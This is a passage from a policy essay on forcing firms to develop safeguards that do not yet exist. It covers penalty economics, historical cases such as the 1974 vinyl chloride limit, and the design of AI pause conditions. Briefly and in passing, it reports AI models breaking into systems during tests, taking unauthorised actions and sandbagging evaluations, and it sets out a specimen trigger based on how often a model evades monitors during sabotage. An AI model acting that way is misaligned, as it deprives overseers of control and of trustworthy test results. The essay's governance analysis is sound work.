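The smaller penalty works better because the firm expects to pay more under it. Rearranging the formula shows that the expected penalty, (1 − w)F, must exceed k + c/p, which here is 60 + 30/0.5 = 120. The expected penalty is 100 in the first example and 160 in the second.

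The same calculation explains why it is hard to force firms to develop techniques that are still distant. If the chance of success is only 10 percent, the expected penalty has to exceed $360 million (60 + 30/0.1). A fine of $200 million is then too small even if the firm is certain to pay it. The regulator needs a much larger penalty, which it will probably be less willing to impose.

A regulator can avoid this problem by reserving waivers for firms that tried to comply, as the good-faith test in the 1970 car law was meant to do. Suppose the penalty is again $1,000 million, but a firm that did the research and failed has a 90 percent chance of a waiver, while a firm that did nothing has no chance. Doing nothing then costs the full $1,000 million, while doing the research has an expected cost of 30 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = $110 million. This approach works only if the regulator can tell serious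 research from a show of effort, and if an idle firm believes it would have to pay.

The formula leaves out any profit from the new technique, which was a major motive for the CFC producers. It also treats the chance of a waiver as fixed, although firms can influence it.

It fits voluntary AI policies poorly, because the company that decides on the research also decides on the waiver. The only penalties it can't waive come from outside, such as a damaged reputation or a fine for breaking a published framework. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed work in 2026 even though the delays hurt them. Outside pressure may partly explain this, but their leaders may also have feared the harm.

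### Threats that are not worth carrying out

A ruinous penalty makes a waiver more likely because much of the damage falls on people other than the firm. A fine moves money from a company to the government, but closing a large carmaker would also have cost workers their jobs and left customers without cars. By the deadline, the threat could no longer produce the missing technique in time for that year's models. Economists call such a threat time-inconsistent, meaning it is worth making in advance but not worth carrying out when the time comes.

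*Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, gives the example of fuel economy standards. In 1975 Congress set standards for cars from the 1978 model year onwards. In 1984 and 1985 carmakers asked for relief for the following years, and the government granted it only as those model years began. By then it was too late to redesign the cars, so the companies could have complied only by restricting which ones they sold.

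Kleit points out that carmakers did install pollution controls in the 1970s, even though the argument implies that firms will never invest because they know the government will give in. He argues that firms invest because they can't be sure who will decide whether to enforce the standard. In his model, a regulatory agency always wants to enforce the standard, to please the congressional committee that oversees the agency. The president would prefer to relax the standard when enforcement would hurt the country, but may not be able to overrule the agency.

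The firm can improve its product before or after the final decision, but waiting costs more. If it has done too little early work, a president who can grant relief weighs the money that relief would save against the damage to future rules, because a firm that has seen him give in once will do no early work next time.

One result is that a firm either does all the early work or falls far short. Falling slightly short gains it nothing, because a small gap is cheap enough to close that the government will insist on it. To get relief, a firm has to fall far enough short that enforcement would be painful. If a whole industry is nowhere near a standard at the deadline, the standard may be impossible to meet, or falling far short may have been the best strategy, and outsiders can't tell which.

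Kleit also calculated how likely presidential intervention could be before firms stopped complying. If late improvements cost the same as early ones, the limit is about 55 percent. If they cost six times as much, it drops to about 43 percent. Higher late costs make delay riskier for the firm, but they also make enforcement more painful for the government, and over this range the second effect is larger. The limit can fall to 20 percent if the government cares little about the future, for instance because an election is close.

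Kleit concludes that a government may need to be "less 'reasonable'" and leave more of the decision to the agency. That would make the threat more believable, but mistakes would do more harm if the technique really were unattainable. The figures come from a simplified model in which everyone knows the firm's costs, so they show the direction of an effect but not its size in any real industry.

According to *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, a government may in some settings do best to threaten regulation with some probability rather than with certainty, and this threat can be credible and survive later renegotiation. Such a threat is closer to the $200 million fine in the example above than to an absolute deadline.

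### Holding back, and rivals who don't

Firms may also do less research to keep the next rule weak. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, studied a regulator that can't commit to a standard and doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. As Puller summarises the argument, an industry that decides jointly on its research then has a reason to do too little, because visible progress invites a stricter standard, which is known as the ratchet effect. Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, studied a rule with this effect built in, an energy-efficiency programme for televisions that explicitly bases future minimum standards on the products already on sale.

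A regulator can weaken this strategy by gathering more information itself. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that regulators such as the EPA, which held hearings on car emissions from 1972 to 1975, produce knowledge for suppliers, consumer advocates and the regulated companies as well as for themselves. The ozone treaty's expert panels did the same on a larger scale.

Competition weakens it too. In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard, firms do their research, and the regulator then revises the standard based on the results. A firm that can comply cheaply may also want a stricter rule because it will cost rivals more. Puller gives the example of Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher standards.

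With a single firm and a regulator that cannot commit, the firm does no research, and society gets 83 percent of the possible benefit, compared with 98 percent when the regulator commits. With two competing firms, society gets 99 percent without commitment and 100 percent with it. Commitment matters less here because if one firm held back on research, the other could innovate and leave it facing a stricter standard with only an expensive way to comply. In some versions of the model, where one firm's costs are moderately higher than the other's, the regulator gets more research by not committing.

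This depends on the innovator keeping most of the benefit. When 80 percent of one firm's new technology leaks to its rival, neither firm does any research. This is a problem for AI safety because publishing a better safeguard lets everyone use it but removes much of the competitive reason to invent it.

Puller warns that his results are sensitive to the equations and numbers he chose. He also assumes that research always succeeds and that a firm can meet any standard if it spends enough, so his model covers techniques that are expensive but not ones that don't exist yet. The model also leaves out retaliation like that faced by smart-gun dealers.

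A firm that tells the regulator a strict standard is achievable can be as self-interested as one that calls it impossible. In 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, but did not mention that it had applied for a patent. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

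The competitive motive is weak among AI companies so far, because it depends on someone requiring the other companies to match one company's success. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better, which is a mild, private version of such a requirement.

### The 1974 vinyl chloride limit

People who doubt industry claims of impossibility often cite vinyl chloride, a gas that manufacturers turn into the plastic PVC. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers at its Louisville plant had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer that struck no more than about 30 Americans a year. Known deaths among vinyl chloride workers soon reached 13.

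The industry's limit for the air in its plants was 500 parts per million. In April the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed an emergency limit of 50. Days later, a study sponsored by the industry found the same cancer in mice exposed to that level. In October OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 part per million, averaged over eight hours. Nobody knew of a safe level, so OSHA chose roughly the lowest level that instruments could reliably detect.

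The Manufacturing Chemists' Association had said that any limit below 50 parts per million was "all but impossible to meet" and would mean liquidating a major industry, according to *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes* on the campaign website Cry Wolf Project. OSHA's own consultants doubted that PVC plants could average less than 10 to 15 parts per million. OSHA agreed that plants couldn't soon reach 1 part per million in every job, but expected them to reach it in most jobs "in time", perhaps with new technology.

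Manufacturers sued and lost. In *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit held that OSHA could require technology that did not yet exist, and suggested that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". The court had some evidence for this, since the companies had made similar predictions about the 50-part limit and then improved within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 parts per million to 12–13 within months.

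Both main industries complied fully within 18 months, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress. They spent $228–278 million, compared with the roughly $1 billion that OSHA's consultants had forecast. Most of the changes were expected, such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation and automating dirty jobs. An unexpected "stripping" process, on the market within a year, reduced exposure and also improved PVC production.

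The rule was easier to meet than a strict limit of 1 part per million would have been. Where engineering could not get the level that low, companies had to reduce it as far as they could and give workers respirators, which already existed. Full compliance therefore doesn't prove that the air in every plant met the limit. The court also expected OSHA to grant relief to any company that proved it could not comply for reasons beyond its control.

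The fallback, respirators, protected workers from the start, and the requirement was believable because enforcing it did not mean closing the industry. Respirators were bulky, expensive and unpopular, so companies still had a reason to clean the air. In the model's terms, this was a moderate penalty with a low chance of a waiver. But it depended on a crude safeguard that worked while engineers developed a better one, and many hazards have no such safeguard.

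### Forecast costs and actual costs

Several studies have compared the forecast costs of rules with their actual costs and found industry forecasts inaccurate. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes Hart Hodges's comparison for 12 environmental and workplace rules. The forecasts came mostly from industry. All were too high, and 11 were more than double the actual cost.

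Forecasts by government agencies are less one-sided. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) found that agencies had overestimated the total cost of 12 of 25 rules and underestimated it for 6. In a later government review of 40 rules that Simpson cites, 16 forecasts were too high, 12 were too low and 12 were about right. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) made 34 further comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

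Innovation accounts for some of the overestimates. In *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023) looked at 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that forecasting errors usually came from underestimating innovation and misjudging what would have happened without the rule. But Harrington and colleagues found that total costs were often overestimated because rules cut pollution by less than predicted. For the EPA and OSHA rules they studied, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as too high. A rule that cost less than forecast can therefore look more successful than it was.

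Simpson also objects that averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost, as some studies do, can show a bias where there is none. Suppose an agency forecasts that two rules will cost 100 each, and they end up costing 50 and 150. Its forecasts are right on average, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33, so it appears to overestimate by a third. Using a different test on 18 pairs of forecast and actual costs, he could not rule out that agency forecasts were correct on average, though individual forecasts were often far off. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

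Cost estimates for projects that governments pay for themselves tend to be too low instead. Harrington and colleagues note that the agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead, so neither gains from a high estimate, whereas a regulated company usually does. A claim about feasibility deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest or comes from someone with little at stake. Honda's engine was better evidence than the Detroit carmakers' testimony. Similarly, RAND's judgement that nobody could yet stop a state from stealing model weights if it made the theft a top priority is better evidence than the same statement from an AI company.

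None of these studies can show how often claims of impossibility are true. To compare forecast and actual costs, researchers need a rule that companies complied with. If legislators abandon a requirement because nobody can meet it, there is no actual cost to measure. The studies support discounting an industry's cost forecasts, but they are much weaker grounds for assuming that someone will find a way to comply.

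### How much eight cases can show

The famous cases aren't a random sample. Writers return to the catalytic converter, the ozone treaty and vinyl chloride because they make good stories, and people who run a website of false alarms have no reason to list the true ones. Legislators must also have dropped some proposals after industry called them impossible, and there is little record of these. Some may have been achievable and others not, so it isn't clear which way their absence biases the sample.

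Governments also choose which requirements to adopt. Game theory predicts that countries will sign an environmental treaty only when it costs them little, in which case its success would be weak evidence of what treaties can do. Dugoua argues that the Montreal Protocol was an exception. Her study is one of the few with a comparison group, and nobody has found one for most of the other cases.

The eight cases in the table are far too few to separate the five possible explanations. The ozone treaty had capable producers, rivals who were also bound by it, limited exemptions and several techniques that were nearly ready, and any of these could have been decisive. The three AI cases are only a few years old, and they are not independent because they involve some of the same companies.

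Comparisons within a case are more useful because more stays the same. One law covered all three exhaust pollutants, with the same companies and the same possibility of delay, and the pollutant that was hardest to control took longest. This is fair evidence that the distance between a limit and existing technology matters, although Congress also relaxed the limit for that pollutant for medical reasons.

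Comparing Sweden with California is the best test of who should carry the burden, because both were waiting for the same disposal method. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the Swedish companies also had more to lose. Their reactors were nearly finished, whereas California had exempted the plants already under way.

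## What a pause condition for AI would need

Governments could enforce their requirements on carmakers, refiners and reactor owners, but an AI company that promises to pause has to enforce the promise on itself, and it can waive or rewrite it without asking anyone. Timing is also harder, because Congress could name a model year but nobody can name the date on which a model will cross a threshold. OpenAI had only a few days of test results before it had to act on Astra. A model can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The exhaust limits applied to every company selling cars in the United States, whereas one AI company's pause leaves its rivals free to continue.

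The table shows which of these problems the proposals of late 2026 would reduce.

| Problem | What would help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No outside enforcer | Amodei's outline for a law, or any of the three bills that let the government block models | None has become law |
| The company can waive its own rule | The same proposals, since officials would decide | Officials can also give way, as the EPA did |
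| Nobody can set a date | Risk assessments each time a company starts training a frontier model | An ability may appear after the assessment |
| Harm before release | Amodei's proposed power to block training and internal use | The MONITOR Act's approval rule covers only release |
| Rivals are not bound | Any federal law, for American companies | Developers in China and elsewhere |

In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it does little to meet any of these needs. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." For now, the strength of a pause condition depends only on how it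 is worded and how hard it is to change.

### The trigger and ambiguous results

Nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so a trigger has to go off early. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which the Carnegie Endowment paper quotes, set a numerical safety margin. Anthropic tested its models each time their effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods, grew fourfold. It wanted the tests to go off at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided setting off one test could then grow at most fourfold before the next, leaving it a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 below the dangerous level. This works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024.

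Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) recommends that companies start measuring early signs that AI is speeding up AI research, and pause if those signs appear before the necessary protections are in place.

Some results will be unclear whatever the test. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely, so a company that pauses whenever it can't rule one out would eventually have to stop every model. Waiting for proof that a model has the ability will usually mean stopping too late.

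A rough calculation helps to choose a standard between these. Suppose a pause would cause a loss of C, continuing with a dangerous model would cause a loss of L, and the chance that the model is dangerous is p. Pausing has the smaller expected loss if pL > C, or p > C ÷ L. If L is 20 times C, the company should stop once it thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance of danger. Nobody knows C or L precisely, but "probably not dangerous" is clearly too weak a reason to continue when L is much larger than C. Under a 5 percent rule, Anthropic would almost certainly have had to treat its models as having crossed its automated-research threshold in July 2026, when most of the researchers assessing them only leaned towards thinking they had not.

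A low standard of evidence produces more false alarms, which METR worried about from the start. Staff who have been through several needless pauses may stop taking the tests seriously. One compromise is a short automatic pause while testers gather better evidence, but the condition must still state what happens if the evidence remains unclear.

Writing the trigger down early also helps, because people get used to things that once alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes triggers someone might have chosen in 2020, such as a model appearing deceptive or pretending to share its developers' aims, and notes that models have since met them. Some of those triggers may have been badly chosen, since a weak model that deceives people can do little damage. But a company that discards an old trigger should have to explain what was wrong with it.

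### What has to stop

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) ties the scope of a pause to which safeguard is missing. In its example, a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer can't reliably stop the model from doing so, it should not release the model or let its own staff use it. If the developer can't protect the weights from theft, it should secure them as well as possible and build no more models with that ability until its security improves.

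A narrow pause may achieve little. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research would cause a longer delay, postponing full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept up the practice throughout the period of rapid progress.

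Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a much broader limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and only a limited share could go to research on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Lifland, Larsen and Dean all write for the AI Futures Project, which favours such caps, so I would trust the order of these estimates more than the numbers.

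If several companies pause together, they also have to decide where each one stops. *AI breakout time*, a proposal modelled on the nuclear deal with Iran, mentions freezing every company at its current level or letting those behind catch up with the leader. Companies that are behind have a reason to refuse a freeze, because it preserves the leader's advantage, and the leader has a reason to refuse a deal that lets them catch up.

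### Who decides, and on what proof

So far, the companies decide what the limits are. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei proposed a way to slow the industry while his own company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, he has a large financial interest in where the limits are set.

Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei proposes a law under which such evaluators would check that safeguards work as described, but only the government could block a model. Lifland would still rather have officials make these disputed judgements than companies, which have to weigh public safety against their own profits.

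The hardest part of a pause condition to write is the evidence needed to resume. Many people in the industry favour halting a company's development until it convinces outside auditors that its model is safe. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing argument that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could continue dangerous development with official approval. Sweden's approval of its first nuclear waste plan is a fair warning of this risk.

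A measured result, such as the share of attacks a filter blocks, is easier to defend. For some dangers, though, nobody has a good measurement, and METR accepted that a company might then have to pause indefinitely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. That could happen if rivals catch up while work on the missing safeguard stalls. If a company can't describe any result that would allow it to restart, it should admit this when it promises to pause, because investors and staff will otherwise assume the pause would be short.

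### During the pause, and if the company breaks its promise

A company that stops training still has the model that prompted the pause. It has to guard the model's weights, limit who can use it, and assign people to develop the missing safeguard. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to plan its finances for a pause and to keep existing models available to its partners, which would have made stopping more affordable.

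The pauses of summer 2026 show some measures that interim requirements could include. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses at both companies a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions and thought serious preventative controls were still missing.

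A company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks its reputation. GovAI thought Anthropic's old promise had increased that risk, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. It suggested that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, which outsiders could check more easily than a judgement about risk. A company could go further and give an independent trustee a deposit, which the company would forfeit if it broke its promise. Like the fines in the investment model, the deposit would have to be large enough to influence the company's decisions but still likely to be collected.

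### Escape clauses

The escape clause that METR suggested in 2023 was demanding. A developer could continue past its own limits if it believed that rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing this, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that:

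- it was invoking the clause;
- its own development was no longer safe;
- AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, not a hypothetical future one;
- it should be accountable for the decision to proceed.

Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment gives a much looser example, in which a company may drop its commitments if someone who does not follow them "is close to building more capable models than ours". The rival's model doesn't have to be dangerous, and the company doesn't have to disclose anything. In a note, Karnofsky quotes fuller wording from METR that requires "strong reason to think" that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models. Under that wording, the company would consider this "a dire situation" and ask the US government for its views.

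Even METR's wording doesn't require the company to tell the public that it is using the exception, though Anthropic and OpenAI later added that requirement to their own clauses. METR's wording also doesn't set an end date. A useful disclosure would name the missing safeguard, give the evidence about the rival, estimate how much danger the company itself is adding, and state when the exception expires.

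Critics think such clauses make the promise meaningless. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so some rival is nearly always close, and the company that wants to continue decides whether the clause applies. One company's use of its clause can also allow others to use theirs. Suppose three companies have Karnofsky's looser clause and a fourth has no policy. Once the fourth gets close to the leader, the leader may drop its commitments, and it then counts as a reckless rival for the other two. GovAI concluded that the escape clause had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although many people had understood the pause as binding.

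The best defence of the escape clause is that the disclosure it requires deters companies from using it, because a company that tells its government that its own work could cause a catastrophe invites an order to stop. But an escape clause restrains a company only if changing the policy is harder than using the clause. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 instead of invoking the clause, so it never had to make the disclosure.

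### Pausing together

Companies would have less need of an escape clause if they all stopped at once. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the ability and put safeguards in place.
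5. Each resumes only after meeting a safety threshold.

The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or a law. Alaga and Schuett considered the scheme promising but saw a particular obstacle in antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. A joint promise not to train or release models could look like such an agreement, even if its purpose is safety.

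Companies face the least legal risk if each decides alone to pause after reading a rival's public warning, but then none is obliged to stop. A signed agreement is more dependable but more open to a lawsuit. A shared auditor might not remove that risk, because the companies would still have agreed in advance to follow its findings. If a law required the pause, they would be complying with the law rather than with an agreement among themselves.

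This helps explain why companies keep asking for the government's help. According to Nolan, more than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development, and Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism". Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one company would only change who leads. It wanted leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others.

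### Four ways to handle an unknown safeguard

A company that doesn't yet know how to safeguard against a dangerous ability can name the ability and leave the safeguard undefined, as OpenAI did for Critical models. With Astra, waiting let the company learn from a real model before writing the standard, but by then it also knew which requirements would delay the release. A company can also easily meet a promise to define the standard later by writing only a vague description.

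A pause condition can instead specify only the result that the safeguard must achieve. Engineers can then choose the method, as they could under the exhaust limits, and outsiders can see if the company later lowers the requirement. The result must be measurable, which "acceptable risk" is not. For loss of control, the available tests may not show how a model behaves outside them.

Of these options, only a promise to stop protects anyone if the safeguard never arrives. A real pause might also convince governments that the danger was serious. Karnofsky's objections about distorted risk assessments and less careful rivals count against such a promise. GovAI never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and on balance it preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

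Anthropic now publishes research goals with dates, so people can check whether it meets them on time. GovAI thinks these goals make the company's progress easier to judge than the old, undefined level-4 standard did. But missing a goal doesn't trigger a pause.

I think the best policy combines three of these: a required result, dated research goals for reaching it, and a promise to stop if the company misses those goals. A company that won't promise to stop should still publish the first two. Leaving the safeguard undefined is reasonable only for dangers that nobody can yet measure, and even then the company can state what it will do in the meantime.

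### A specimen clause

The clause below is for an imaginary company, and the numbers are invented. It covers a model that can evade the company's monitoring. In 2025, Google DeepMind listed its suggested safeguard for this danger as "Future work".

1. *Trigger.* At set points during training, outside testers instruct the model to carry out hidden sabotage in at least 200 trials. The threshold is a 5 percent rate of evading the monitors.
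2. *Ambiguity.* The company treats the threshold as crossed unless the testers are 95 percent confident that the true rate is below it.
3. *Scope.* The company stops training this model and any more capable one. It may use the model only for safety research on isolated computers, under the strictest security it has. Existing products stay on sale.
4. *Decision.* The testers publish their finding within 14 days, and the company's executives can't overrule it.
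5. *Resumption.* Training restarts when improved monitors pass new trials that the company has not seen.
6. *Escape.* The company may restart without passing if the testers confirm that a rival is using or selling a model that fails the same test. It must publish the evidence, its own results and a statement that its model is unsafe 30 days beforehand. The exception lasts 90 days.
7. *Changes.* A weaker version takes effect after six months and never covers a model already in training.
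8. *Breach.* The company forfeits a deposit to a trustee, who spends it on outside safety research.

Suppose the model evades the monitors in 6 of 200 trials. That 3 percent rate looks safe, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as about 5.8 percent at the chosen confidence level, so training stops. If the testers run 800 trials and the rate is still 3 percent, the upper estimate falls to about 4.2 percent and training can resume. The clause works well here because nobody has to argue about whether 3 percent is reassuring, and the company has a good reason to pay for more trials.

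More trials don't help if the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when told to. A model that did it unprompted could pass all 800 trials, and the clause would let the company continue training it.

Suppose the model fails clearly, and two months into the pause a rival releases a more capable one. Under Karnofsky's looser wording, the company could restart at once if the rival had no similar commitments. Under the specimen clause, it must first show that the rival's model fails the same test. The testers can buy access to the model but can't see the rival's internal monitors, so they can't confirm a failure unless the rival cooperates. Without that cooperation, the company has to stay paused. The six-month delay and the protection for models already in training prevent it from quietly rewriting the rule.

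A company that has put down a deposit can still break its promise to pause. If the deposit is $2 billion and each month of delay costs $500 million, a company that expects to wait more than four months saves money by forfeiting the deposit. A bigger deposit would keep a company to its promise for longer, but fewer companies would agree to one.

A federal law could give the testers access to every American developer's monitors and replace the deposit with an order to stop. But if the rival were Chinese, the testers would probably have no access, and officials would have to rely on the public product and whatever intelligence they had to decide whether to grant the exception.
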